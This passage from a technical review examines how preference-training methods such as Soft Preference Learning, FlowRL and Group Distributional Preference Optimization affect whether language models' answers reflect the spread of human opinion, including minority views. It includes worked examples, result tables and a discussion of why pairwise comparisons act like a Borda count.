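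This repair brings back part of the original problem, because a threshold that removes gibberish can also make a reasonable answer less likely if the reference model seldom gives it. Suppose raters are evenly split between two answers, and the reference model gives the first a probability above the threshold and the second a probability of 1 percent, which is below it. The formula makes the second answer a hundred times rarer than the first. The thresholds in the experiments were between 0.1 and 0.5. Almost no complete answer of normal length has a probability that high, so the researchers presumably applied the thresholds token by token, although their proof is about complete answers.

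To test the conditional version, they generated two answers to each prompt and compared the policy's relative preference between them with the reward model's. With the best threshold at each reward scale they tried, the KL divergence between the two preferences fell by 13 to 30 percent on Llama-2-7B and by 19 to 41 percent on OPT-1.3B. The largest reductions were from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT.

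The OPT figure is also limited because the researchers divided the rewards in that run by 0.1, arguing that rescaled scores may better approximate the true ones. This multiplied every score gap by ten, so the target was much more lopsided than the preferences the reward model had learned. An 80 to 20 split under the original scores would become about a million to one under the rescaled ones.

The measured entropy went down, which is surprising for a method derived from an entropy term. On Llama, it was 0.79 with the conditional version and 1.05 with standard training, in the same runs that produced the drop from 2.23 to 1.57. Entropy also decreased in every other setting. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold may concentrate the model on likely text. The entropy figures are so small that they are probably averages per token. Answers more than doubled in length in this comparison,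 so the variety among whole answers could still have increased.

So a policy can match its reward model more closely while its measured variety falls. The experiment does not show whether the reward model matched the preferences of any group of people. Xiao and colleagues want the policy to match the reward model only on questions of opinion with no single correct answer, but their test prompts came from a general dataset of chatbot conversations.

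### Separating entropy from closeness to the reference model

The nonsense problem shows why developers can't simply drop the reference model. Slocum and colleagues keep it, but give it a separate weight. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, maximizes

average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

The cross-entropy is the average of −log π_ref(y) over the policy's answers, so it is high when the policy often produces text that the reference model would rarely produce. Subtracting entropy from cross-entropy gives the KL divergence, so setting α equal to β is equivalent to standard training. Raising α above β increases variety without strengthening the pull toward the reference model. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 gives the plain version of preference matching. Developers can also train the model directly on preference pairs, using a version of the DPO loss with two weights instead of one.

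The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α). For two answers, this means

π(A) / π(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)]^(β/α) × [share preferring A / share preferring B]^(1/α)

The table applies this formula to the 80 to 20 case with β = 0.1. Its figures are calculated for the best policy, not measured from trained models.

| α | Minority answer, even reference model | Minority answer, reference model 99 to 1 for the majority answer |
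|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (standard training) | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.2 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 5.9% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 20% | 14% |

At α = 1, what Slocum and colleagues call proportional representation matches the raters' split exactly only if the reference model gives both answers equal probability. If the reference model favors the majority answer 99 to 1, the minority answer gets about 14 percent instead of 20. That is still far more than the roughly 0.25 percent it would get under a standard KL penalty with β at 1. If the reference model favors the minority answer 99 to 1, that answer gets about 28 percent.

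The published story example used an α twice as large as β, so α would be 0.2 when β is 0.1. If the reference model favors neither answer, these values turn an 80 to 20 preference into odds of about 1,000 to 1. With the four proposals in the inequality survey, the model would name the minimum wage 99.2 percent of the time, which is almost exactly the collapsed policy that Slocum and colleagues use to illustrate the problem. A setting can visibly diversify the names and plots of stories, where many versions earn similar rewards, but do very little to increase how often the model expresses an opinion that raters clearly disfavor.

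### The quality cost of a higher alpha

Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on a public dataset of chatbot preferences, with β at 0.1 and α between 0.1 and 1.1. For each of 500 prompts, they drew 16 answers and scored their diversity using embeddings and ratings by GPT-4o-mini. They compared these scores with three measures of quality: the win rate on a chatbot benchmark, the average reward from a separate reward model, and closeness to the reference model.

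Across all nine combinations of a diversity measure and a quality measure, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than raising DPO's temperature. In six of the nine, it also beat sampling methods that discard unlikely tokens before raising the temperature. Slocum and colleagues point out that α, unlike temperature, flattens the probabilities of complete answers without changing their order, so the best answers remain the most likely.

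Quality still fell as α rose, and the method worked best at settings between standard training and the proportional one. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noisy ratings may be one reason. Raters disagreed 37 percent of the time in the dataset they used, and researchers think much of this disagreement is random. Suppose everyone prefers answer A, but one judgment in five is a mistake. The data will show an 80 to 20 split, and a policy at α = 1 will give the worse answer one time in five. Exaggerating the majority would correct these mistakes, but it would erase a real minority preference if the 20 percent reflected one, so no single value of α is right for both cases.

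The formula suggests another reason. At α = 1 and β = 0.1, the policy raises the reference model's probabilities to the power 0.1. Text that was a trillion times less likely than a fluent answer becomes only about 16 times less likely, unless the reward model penalizes it. The exponent therefore reduces the reference model's suppression of bad text as well as its bias against minority answers. Slocum and colleagues report that even their highest settings never produced mostly nonsense, so the reward information must have offset some of the increase in bad text.

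Their mathematics experiments show that the drawback can appear when α is only slightly above the standard setting of 0.1. They trained another version of Mistral-7B and drew 128 attempts at each of 200 problems from a school mathematics dataset. The table compares DPO with Soft Preference Learning at α = 0.11.

| Problems | DPO, one attempt | Soft Preference Learning, one attempt | DPO, 128 attempts | Soft Preference Learning, 128 attempts |
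|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 34.2% | 24.3% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Medium | 9.0% | 5.8% | 85.3% | 81.1% |
| Hard | 1.4% | 1.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

Variety helps when a model gets 128 attempts at a hard problem, because only one has to succeed. When the model had one attempt at an easy problem, variety lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Most chatbot users read only one answer, so the single-attempt figures are closer to their experience. The model lost a good deal of accuracy at α = 0.11, yet that setting would hardly help a minority preference, since the formula would still turn an 80 to 20 split of opinion into about 300,000 to 1.

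This result may not carry over to questions of opinion, where a less popular answer isn't a mistake. But the same chatbot answers both kinds of question, and the experiments used one value of α for all prompts. A developer would probably want a high α for contested questions and a low one for arithmetic, and would need some way to tell the two apart.

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the probabilities that models gave to the options in factual multiple-choice tests matched how often those options were correct. Higher values of α made the models less overconfident, with similar accuracy. The experiment did not test whether the probabilities matched the distribution of people's views.

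The researchers came closest to testing values in an appendix on political opinions. They used the 60 statements of the Political Compass, an online test with economic and social questions, and had each model write 32 open-ended responses to every statement. GPT-4o-mini rated each response from 1 (strong disagreement) to 4 (strong agreement), and the researchers measured how much the ratings varied. For the typical statement, Soft Preference Learning with α at twice β produced more varied stances than DPO at its normal temperature, and about as much variety as DPO at a temperature of 1.4. Soft Preference Learning also produced more coherent text than DPO at the higher temperature.

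This shows that the method can widen the range of political stances a model takes, which is more relevant to human values than varied names for doctors. But the appendix contains no survey responses from people, so we can't tell whether the stances appeared in the right proportions. The experiment in the appendix also used a setting well below the proportional one.

Incoherent text can also increase the measured spread. One published response from the high-temperature DPO model, to a statement about class and nationality, breaks down into fragments of words and code, but GPT-4o-mini rated it as strong agreement. Some of the model's apparent range of opinion may therefore come from ratings of incoherent text.

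### Later methods for reasoning and creative writing

Researchers have since developed reward matching mainly to improve models' reasoning. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used a GFlowNet objective to train models on mathematics and programming. The target probability of each answer is proportional to the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(15r), where r is the answer's reward, rescaled within its group of attempts.

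On six mathematics benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter FlowRL model averaged 48.4 percent, compared with 43.3 for PPO and 38.3 for GRPO, another common algorithm that maximizes reward. It did slightly worse than GRPO on one of the six. GPT-4o-mini also rated FlowRL's solutions to competition problems as nearly twice as diverse as those of PPO, the most diverse of the other methods. In one example, the GRPO model kept returning to the same inequality and failed, while the FlowRL model tried a different assumption and solved the problem.

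FlowRL's target has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, with β at 1/15, or about 0.07, which is within the usual range for preference training. So the form of the target probably doesn't explain the extra variety. Weaker penalties in the competing methods, FlowRL's adjustments for answer length, or differences in how far training had progressed could all contribute. With unscaled Bradley–Terry scores and a reference model that gives two answers equal probability, FlowRL's target would turn an 80 to 20 split in preferences into odds of about a billion to one. A method that works well for finding several correct proofs could therefore suppress a minority opinion almost completely.

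To turn rewards into probabilities, FlowRL needs their total for each prompt, which it trains a small extra network to estimate. In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced this network's output with random noise and got an average accuracy of 36.2 percent, compared with 35.6 percent for the original. The network also made training unstable, causing extremely large adjustments to the model in 55 of 421 steps.

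Their replacement estimates the total from the batch of answers that training already generates. With it, a 14-billion-parameter model reached a rating of 2048 on the competitive programming site Codeforces, 144 points above a FlowRL model of the same size. A 235-billion-parameter model also trained stably with this method, which removes one practical objection to using GFlowNets on large systems. But if training does equally well with a meaningless estimate of the total, as in the experiment with random noise, high accuracy is poor evidence that the policy has reached its target distribution. Liu and colleagues say that their mathematical result describes the intended endpoint and doesn't guarantee that training reaches it.

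*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the DPO loss and changes the training pairs. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. The method then picks the most unusual of the high-scoring answers as the winner and the most typical of the low-scoring answers as the loser. It measures how unusual an answer is by the model's own probabilities, by how rarely the answer's words appear, or by another model's judgment.

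They tested this on creative tasks. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random person, it chose the name Astrid more than 10 percent of the time. Their method made names, birthplaces and occupations up to 45.6 percent more diverse than DPO did, with no loss of quality. On a story-writing task, diversity rose by 74.6 percent, and win rates were similar to those of standard methods.

Lanchantin and colleagues want all high-reward answers to have similar probabilities, which is a sensible goal for fictional characters. On the inequality question, if all four proposals counted as good answers, the method would push the model toward naming each one 25 percent of the time, and lower taxes would appear at two and a half times its share in the survey. None of these three later studies tested a model's answers on questions of value. FlowRL and GFlowRL mostly reward correct solutions, and Diverse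 Preference Optimization rewards answers for being unusual as well as good, so their objectives don't account for how many people hold a view.

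## Whether varied answers match the spread of human opinion

A model's answers can differ in their wording, in the ideas they contain, or in the values they express. "Raise the minimum wage" and "lift the legal wage floor" differ only in wording. One answer might defend a higher minimum wage because it reduces poverty, and another because it cuts welfare spending. These answers contain different ideas but recommend the same policy. An answer also expresses different values if it recommends lower taxes on the wealthy and argues that creating jobs matters more than narrowing the income gap. Most experiments with reward-proportional sampling measured some mixture of these three kinds of difference, but the claim that a model represents more people depends on differences in values.

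### How variety can grow without a minority view

The entropy of a model's texts has two parts:

entropy of texts = entropy of positions + average entropy of the texts within each position

Suppose a model always recommends the minimum wage but has eight equally likely ways to word it. Its answers have three bits of entropy, all from the wording and none from the position. A model that matched the inequality survey exactly, with one fixed sentence for each proposal, would have only 1.68 bits, so the model with a single opinion would look more diverse if diversity were measured from the texts.

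Researchers can avoid this by sorting answers by position before measuring entropy, but a minority view can still be missing from the answers. The three policies below never recommend lower taxes, which 10 percent of the survey's respondents prefer.

| Policy | Minimum wage | Education and training | Basic income | Lower taxes | Entropy (bits) | Answers to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0.47 | 35% |
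| Second | 60% | 22% | 18% | 0% | 1.37 | 10% |
| Third | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% | 1.58 | 32% |

Entropy more than triples between the first policy and the third, while the share of answers favoring lower taxes stays at zero. The second policy comes closest to the survey, since only 10 percent of its answers would have to change to match it, but it omits the view of one person in ten. A low average distance can therefore hide the loss of a minority preference, so researchers need to check the rarer answers separately.

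Raising the temperature would not bring the missing view back, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. Changing the temperature also can't reorder the options, because raising two probabilities to the same positive power leaves the larger one larger.

Suppose a model names the minimum wage 60 percent of the time, lower taxes 25 percent, education 10 percent and a basic income 5 percent. To match the survey, 20 percent of its answers would have to change. Adjusting the temperature reduces this only to about 16 percent, at a temperature of about 1.2. At every temperature, the model names lower taxes more often than education, although twice as many survey respondents prefer education.

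This holds exactly when each answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. In longer texts, temperature can change how complete answers rank by probability, but nothing makes the new ranking more likely to match the survey.

### Comparing a model's answers with a survey

The standard tests reuse questions that people have already answered. OpinionQA (Santurkar et al., 2023) contains about 1,500 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked its panel of Americans. GlobalOpinionQA (Durmus et al., 2023) uses questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey to compare models' answers with those of people in different countries.

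Researchers turn the survey responses into a target distribution. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Asian public opinion, each respondent counts as one vote for the chosen option, and demographic weights correct for groups that are over- or underrepresented in the survey. Researchers can get the model's distribution from the probabilities it assigns to the option letters, or by asking it the same question many times and counting the answers.

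Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. It equals the share of answers that would have to change for the two sets to match, so the second policy above has a distance of 0.10. Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far each answer would have to move along an ordered scale.

One OpinionQA question asks what priority the federal government should give to increasing spending on education. Among respondents, 53.8 percent said a top priority, 34.0 percent an important but not a top priority, 8.2 percent a lower priority, and 3.9 percent said it should not be done. Suppose one model's answers match this distribution except that 10 percentage points shift from the first option to the second, while another's shift 10 points from the first to the last. Both have a total variation distance of 0.10 from the respondents' answers, but their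 Wasserstein distances are 0.10 and 0.30 if each step on the scale counts as one.

Wasserstein distance penalizes a model only slightly for shifting answers to a neighboring option, which is usually sensible. But a model that replaced every "should not be done" answer with "a lower priority" would have a distance of only about 0.04. The measure also needs options with a meaningful order, which only about 40 percent of OpinionQA's answer sets clearly have, according to *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026).

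Scores from different studies are often hard to compare. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) reports that its GlobalOpinionQA scores aren't comparable with others because it used different questions and produced answers differently. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) found that how well a model's answers match human answers depends on how researchers get them from the model.

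### Recent models and real respondents

Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, tested three commercial models, all older than their developers' current ones. They gave each model the age, sex, education, income, religion and party of 340 respondents to the 2022 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and asked it to predict how each person had answered two questions about vaccines.

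When asked whether vaccines are safe, 70 percent of respondents agreed or strongly agreed, 26 percent chose the neutral answer, and 4 percent disagreed. The table shows how often each model predicted the neutral answer, how much its predictions varied, and how far they were from the distribution of the respondents' answers.

| | Neutral answer | Variance relative to people | Wasserstein distance |
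|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 26% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 0.91 | 0.38 |

GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone would agree, which is the familiar narrowing of opinion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted more varied answers than the real respondents gave, but in the wrong proportions. It predicted that 34 percent would disagree, more than eight times the true share, and that almost no one would be neutral, when a quarter of people were. It would still have scored best of the three on a test that measured only variety.

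A simple statistical model given the same six facts about each person had a distance of only 0.16, though it had the advantage of learning from other respondents to the same survey. The researchers kept each language model's most frequent prediction from ten runs, which can hide some variety, but GPT-5.4-mini's predictions had almost the same narrow spread in a single random run.

On the five-point vaccine safety question, the models were also less accurate for Republicans, missing their answers by 0.86 to 1.62 points on average, compared with about 0.6 for Democrats. On the second question, about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, more formal prompts raised Claude's agreement with individual respondents but made its overall distribution less accurate.

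Tests that compare one question at a time also don't measure how opinions on different questions are related. Suppose half of a population supports both a higher minimum wage and a carbon tax, and the other half opposes both. A model that samples its answers to the two questions independently can match the population's split on each. But half of its pairs of answers will support one policy and oppose the other, a combination of views that nobody in the population holds.

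*Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) examined these combinations with data from about 93,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. Given 200 statements that a person had endorsed, GPT-4o predicted that person's position on new questions correctly 63.5 percent of the time, compared with 54.8 percent when it had no information about the person. Using the majority answer among the most similar respondents was correct 73.7 percent of the time. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the test measures how well a model can predict a person's views from their other views, which question-by-question scores do not measure.

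### Training on measured opinion

If developers want a model's answers to match the share of people who chose each answer in a survey, they can train on those shares directly. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) did this in *No Preference Left Behind* with a method called Group Distributional Preference Optimization. The models they trained with DPO for comparison increasingly favored majority answers and moved further from the answers minorities had chosen.

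Their method separates choosing a position from writing the text. The model first produces a marker for a position, such as "very bad job," and then writes an answer that supports it. The probability of a text is therefore

P(text) = Σ P(position) × P(text, given the position)

where the sum covers all positions. One part of the training loss fits the probabilities of the positions to the survey shares. The other part works like DPO, but it trains the model to prefer text that supports the chosen position over text that supports a different one. A minority answer no longer has to beat the majority answer, because it only competes once the model has chosen the minority position.

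Yao and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write question-and-answer training conversations from GlobalOpinionQA, and trained separate models for the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. They measured the match with Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and is zero when they are identical. These are the results for Pythia-2.8B, which has 2.8 billion parameters.

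| Training | United States | Pakistan | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the examples | 0.122 | 0.126 | 0.137 |
| DPO | 0.352 | 0.328 | 0.386 |
| Group Distributional Preference Optimization | 0.068 | 0.083 | 0.087 |

The new method matched the surveys best, but most of its lead over DPO arose because DPO made the match worse. Imitating examples in the right proportions already reduced the distance from the surveys to between 0.12 and 0.14.

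These distances describe the position markers, but the text after a marker often didn't support the position. When Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o check Pythia's answers, only 57 to 59 percent contained the opinion that the model had just chosen. Users read the text, so they may not see the survey's spread of opinion even when the markers match it well.

In one published example, the trained model was asked how well the European Union had responded to climate change. It answered that the EU had done a "very bad job," as 8 percent of respondents had said. This shows that the model can produce a minority view, but not that it does so 8 percent of the time. The method also requires someone to label the positions and find out how many people hold each one, information that most preference datasets don't include.

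*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) describes an earlier approach, Modular Pluralism (2024), in which each "community" model simulates part of the population and another language model combines their outputs, weighted by group size. Jo objects that this assumes each community model represents its group well. If every community model gives only its group's most popular answer, a view held by a minority in every group gets no weight, even if the group sizes are exactly right.

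Jo instead trained a single model, Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, on the survey answers themselves. The training rewarded it for giving each OpinionQA option a probability that matched the share of survey respondents who chose it. On the 15 percent of questions held out from training, its average Wasserstein distance was 0.13, compared with 0.22 across the whole dataset before training.

Using one temperature for every question reduced the distance to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, half the original distance and slightly better than training, but this requires knowing the survey results in advance. The trained model did almost as well on questions whose results were not in its training data, so it had learned something about public opinion that applies to other questions.

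Jo also trained models on one topic and tested them on others. The models improved in almost every combination, with larger gains when the topics were more closely related. Training on politics or COVID-19 particularly helped with questions about trust in institutions, and training on technology helped with questions about its role in everyday life. A developer might therefore not need a survey on every subject, although subjects less related to the training topic would benefit less.

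Human answers were harder to match when the model had to write short answers without being given options. Jo used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, which surveys 100 people. Asked to name something people read besides books, 49 said magazines, 43 newspapers, 4 road signs and 2 billboards. Training lowered the average total variation distance on new questions from about 0.74 to 0.67 and reduced the share of questions on which the model gave none of the human answers from about 30 percent to 20 percent. These questions test common associations more than values.

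Both kinds of training had side effects. The model trained on OpinionQA did worse on a general knowledge test. The model trained on *Family Feud* did better on that test but got somewhat worse at creative writing. It cut off about one story in three and wrote joke setups without punchlines. Its jokes were more varied than before, so measuring their diversity alone would have missed the problem.

### Stating a distribution and sampling from it

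A model may describe public opinion accurately without reproducing it in its answers. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, in which models often accurately estimated the distribution of a group's opinions but failed to sample individual answers in those proportions.

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, found the same gap with simple random draws. When they asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, to flip a coin that should land heads 0.5 percent of the time, it gave heads a probability of 67.8 percent. For five of the six types of distribution they tested, the model correctly identified the type and its parameters at least 90 percent of the time, but its samples were still far from the correct distribution.

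They trained the model by having it answer each prompt 64 times and giving each answer the reward

2 × (target share − share among the other 63 answers)

If 63 answers to the inequality question named the minimum wage and one named lower taxes, the lower-taxes answer would receive a reward of 2 × (0.10 − 0) = 0.20. Each minimum-wage answer would receive 2 × (0.55 − 62/63), or about −0.87. Training would then make lower taxes more likely and the minimum wage less likely. But an answer receives a reward only if it appears, and a view that earlier training has reduced to one answer in a million will hardly ever be among the 64.

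The size of the reward matters most for rare answers. Arabi and colleagues calculated that if the reward reflected only the direction of the error, an answer with a target of 0.1 percent would keep gaining probability until it reached about 1.1 percent. With the full reward, the model's probability of heads in the coin example fell to 4.1 percent, which was a large improvement but still eight times too high.

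The researchers then gave the model prompts stating how a country's people had answered a GlobalOpinionQA question and asked it to draw one answer. They measured how far the model's answers were from the stated distribution, using total variation distance beyond what a perfect sampler would show by chance. After training, this excess distance was 0.03 to 0.04 on new opinion questions and on a similar task about drawing colored balls. The lowest distance at any of four temperatures was 0.25. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 2.1 percentage points.

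When the prompts left out the shares and the model had to infer them from details such as the respondent's country, training still removed 56 to 69 percent of the excess distance. This setup is closer to ordinary use, where nobody supplies the survey result. The method works only for a fixed list of answers, and Arabi and colleagues leave free-form text to future research.

### Asking the model to list answers and probabilities

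Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, try to close the gap by changing only the prompt. For example, a user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, then picks from the list. The researchers argue that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical one, and that asking for a distribution produces something closer to the range the model learned in pretraining.

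They trace the lost variety partly to the raters' taste for familiar text. They write the reward as

r(y) = true value of y + c × log π_ref(y)

where c measures how much raters favor text that the reference model finds likely. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives a probability proportional to

π_ref(y)^(1 + c/β) × exp(true value/β)

Suppose two answers have the same true value and the reference model favors one of them 9 to 1. If the raters are unbiased, the trained model keeps that ratio. If c equals β, the exponent is 2, so the ratio becomes 81 to 1.

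This is also a problem for methods that sample in proportion to reward. In principle, a policy proportional to exp(r) does not depend on the reference model, but biased ratings make it favor answers that the reference model rates as more probable. With c at 0.5, the same two answers would appear in a 3 to 1 ratio instead of equally often. A method can therefore sample exactly in proportion to its reward model's scores and still reproduce the raters' preference for conventional text.

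To estimate c, *Verbalized Sampling* compares 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, and the estimates of c were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which language model was used to measure typicality. This is good evidence of a bias, but equally correct answers can still differ in clarity. That may explain part of the effect, since clear writing may be both more typical and more helpful.

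Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method, increased diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. The most relevant test for representation used simulated conversations in which one person asks another to donate to a children's charity. The researchers compared the simulated donations with those of real people. Verbalized Sampling brought the distribution of donations closer to the human one than ordinary prompting did. With GPT-4.1, it matched a smaller model that the researchers had trained on the human conversations.

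Other researchers got weaker results. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as asking for many answers, or worse. On simple questions with up to 100 answers each, GPT-4o covered 92.8 percent of the possible answers with a plain request and 87.2 percent when it also had to give probabilities. In tests by Arabi and colleagues, the probabilities their small model wrote were as inaccurate as its samples. *Verbalized Sampling* reports larger gains for more capable models, which may partly explain the difference.

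The stated probabilities are also somewhat ambiguous on questions of value. A model asked for five answers "with their probabilities" could estimate how often each answer appears in text, how likely the model is to give it, or how many people hold that view. These can differ greatly, since a small group may write a large share of the online text about a subject. Only an estimate of how many people hold each view would give the user a target distribution, and it would still need checking against a survey.

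### From survey answers to open-ended advice

People are more likely to ask a chatbot for advice or help with an essay than to give it a list of survey options, and a model that matches a survey may behave differently on those requests. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues tested this in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), using the 62 statements of the Political Compass. Ten of the 12 earlier studies they reviewed had pressed models to choose one of the test's four options. Without that pressure, none of the ten models they tested gave a valid choice for every statement, and several almost never did.

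They then had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B respond to the same statements in free text, for example as a blog post, and told them to take a clear side. On 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in free text. No statement changed from mostly disagree to mostly agree. On economic statements, about two thirds of the changes were toward the right. So even if a developer had adjusted the models' multiple-choice answers to match a population, their free-text answers could have had a different political balance.

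Small changes in wording also changed the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts," but disagreed when asked for its "view." Across ten versions of the prompt, it gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements in multiple choice and to 13 in free text. Even in free text, one prompt was not enough to establish how a model answers on a subject. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the way people use them and limiting conclusions to that setting.

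*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass test as a consistent way to compare many models, citing Rozado's finding that models lean in the same direction across different political questionnaires. It concedes that fixed choices miss the richness of open-ended reasoning. Agreement between questionnaires makes the test more credible as a rough guide to a model's leaning, but doesn't show that the model's essays or advice will express opinions in the same proportions.

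Merzlyakova and colleagues revisited the problem with three newer small models, using multiple choice, rating scales and free text. The format substantially changed the results and sometimes reversed rankings. One passage described a girl who found a mathematics class too easy and a boy who was afraid of failing it. When asked who was bad at mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B chose the girl in multiple choice and answered "Neither of them" in free text. When asked to rate the statement that the boy was bad at mathematics, it chose the middle of the scale.

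Jo's study suggests that training on surveys can change which option letters a model chooses on a survey without changing what it says when someone asks for its opinion. After the OpinionQA training, Jo asked the model eight ordinary questions, including what it thought about the death penalty and universal healthcare, and collected 100 answers to each. Jo found no discernible difference from the model's answers before training, and had expected none because the training had adjusted only the option letters.

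A better test would draw many free-text answers to a question, sort them by position, and compare the share taking each position with survey results. Merzlyakova and colleagues used another language model to sort answers to 158 OpinionQA questions related to gender. But some answers don't fit any of the survey's options. Röttger and colleagues read 100 of the responses that chose no option and found that 63 gave arguments for both sides. Such an answer may help a user and count toward Overton pluralism, but researchers measuring distributional pluralism have to leave it out or decide which side it supports.

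## What pairwise comparisons cannot reveal about minorities

A survey records how many people hold each view, but most preference datasets contain only choices between two answers, pooled from many raters. Even an unlimited number of these choices may not show how many people favor each answer.

Three of the proposals from the inequality survey are a higher minimum wage (A), education and training (B), and lower taxes (C). Two imaginary populations rank them as follows.

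| | Half of the people | The other half | First choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | A, B, C | C, B, A | A 50%, C 50% |
| Population 2 | B, A, C | C, A, B | B 50%, C 50% |

In both populations, people split 50 to 50 on every pair of answers. A developer who sees only the pairwise choices can't tell the populations apart, even though half the people in Population 2 like B best and nobody in Population 1 does.

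The Bradley–Terry model fits both sets of choices perfectly by giving all three answers the same score. Sampling in proportion to exp(r) then produces each answer a third of the time. In Population 1, a third of users would read an answer that is nobody's first choice. Only a third of users in each population would read C, although half rank it first.

This problem doesn't arise with two answers, because everyone who prefers A to B also ranks A first. With three or more, proportional sampling matches first-choice shares only if people split on each pair in the same ratio as the two answers' first-choice shares. In the four-proposal survey, 55 percent rank the minimum wage first and 10 percent rank lower taxes first, so 85 percent of all respondents (55/65) would have to prefer the minimum wage to lower taxes. The true figure could be anywhere from 55 to 90 percent, depending on how the other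 35 percent rank the two.

### Reward learning as a Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyze what a reward model learns from a mixed population. They call anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the model as input, such as who the rater is, "hidden context". They prove that fitting Bradley–Terry scores to data with hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, which is the share of people who prefer an answer to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give any answer any score.

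Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, give a short proof that an answer with a higher score also has higher actual win rates on average. At the best fit, an answer's predicted win rates against all the others must have the same sum as its actual win rates, because otherwise changing its score would improve the fit. An answer with a higher score has higher predicted win rates, so its actual win rates must also have a higher sum.

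A Borda count favors answers that many people rank fairly high, even if few rank them first. Suppose the inequality survey's first choices stay the same, but everyone who doesn't rank lower taxes first ranks them second. Everyone who doesn't rank the minimum wage first ranks it last, and only people who rank a basic income first prefer it to education. The last column shows how often each proposal would appear if answers were sampled in proportion to exp(r), where r is the proposal's best-fitting Bradley–Terry score.

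| Proposal | First choice | Average win rate | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage | 55% | 55% | 26% |
| Education and training | 20% | 50% | 22% |
| Basic income | 15% | 25% | 9% |
| Lower taxes | 10% | 70% | 43% |

A policy that maximized the reward would always recommend lower taxes, the first choice of 10 percent of people, although 55 percent prefer the minimum wage to every alternative. Proportional sampling would still recommend lower taxes most often, in 43 percent of answers. So pooled comparisons can greatly overrepresent a small group's favorite if other people find it acceptable. Such an answer may be a good compromise, but 43 percent is far more than its share of first choices in the survey.

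The Borda count also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. The company asks its users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This barely helps the majority and may seriously harm the students who need the grant.

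Suppose that when an answer mentions a grant, 80 percent of users lose one unit of benefit and 20 percent gain ten. Mentioning the grant adds 1.2 units per user on average, but the comparisons show only that users prefer the answer without it by 80 to 20. The split would be the same if the 20 percent gained very little, or if they were spread evenly across rich and poor families. The pooled data therefore don't show how much the minority would lose if the grant were left out, or whether its members have anything in common.

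Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking of answers by average benefit from pairwise comparisons, however much data there is. But they also show that the learned scores rank the answers correctly, under mild conditions, if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. That assumption is plausible for random errors but not for the Pell Grant example, where the disagreement depends on income and concerns one particular kind of answer. They add that giving more weight to intense preferences isn't always desirable, since catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

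*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the impossibility result to raters who choose with some randomness. In one example, a third of the raters strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average reward, but DPO ranks medium summaries first, although they win only about 50.3 percent of comparisons against either alternative.

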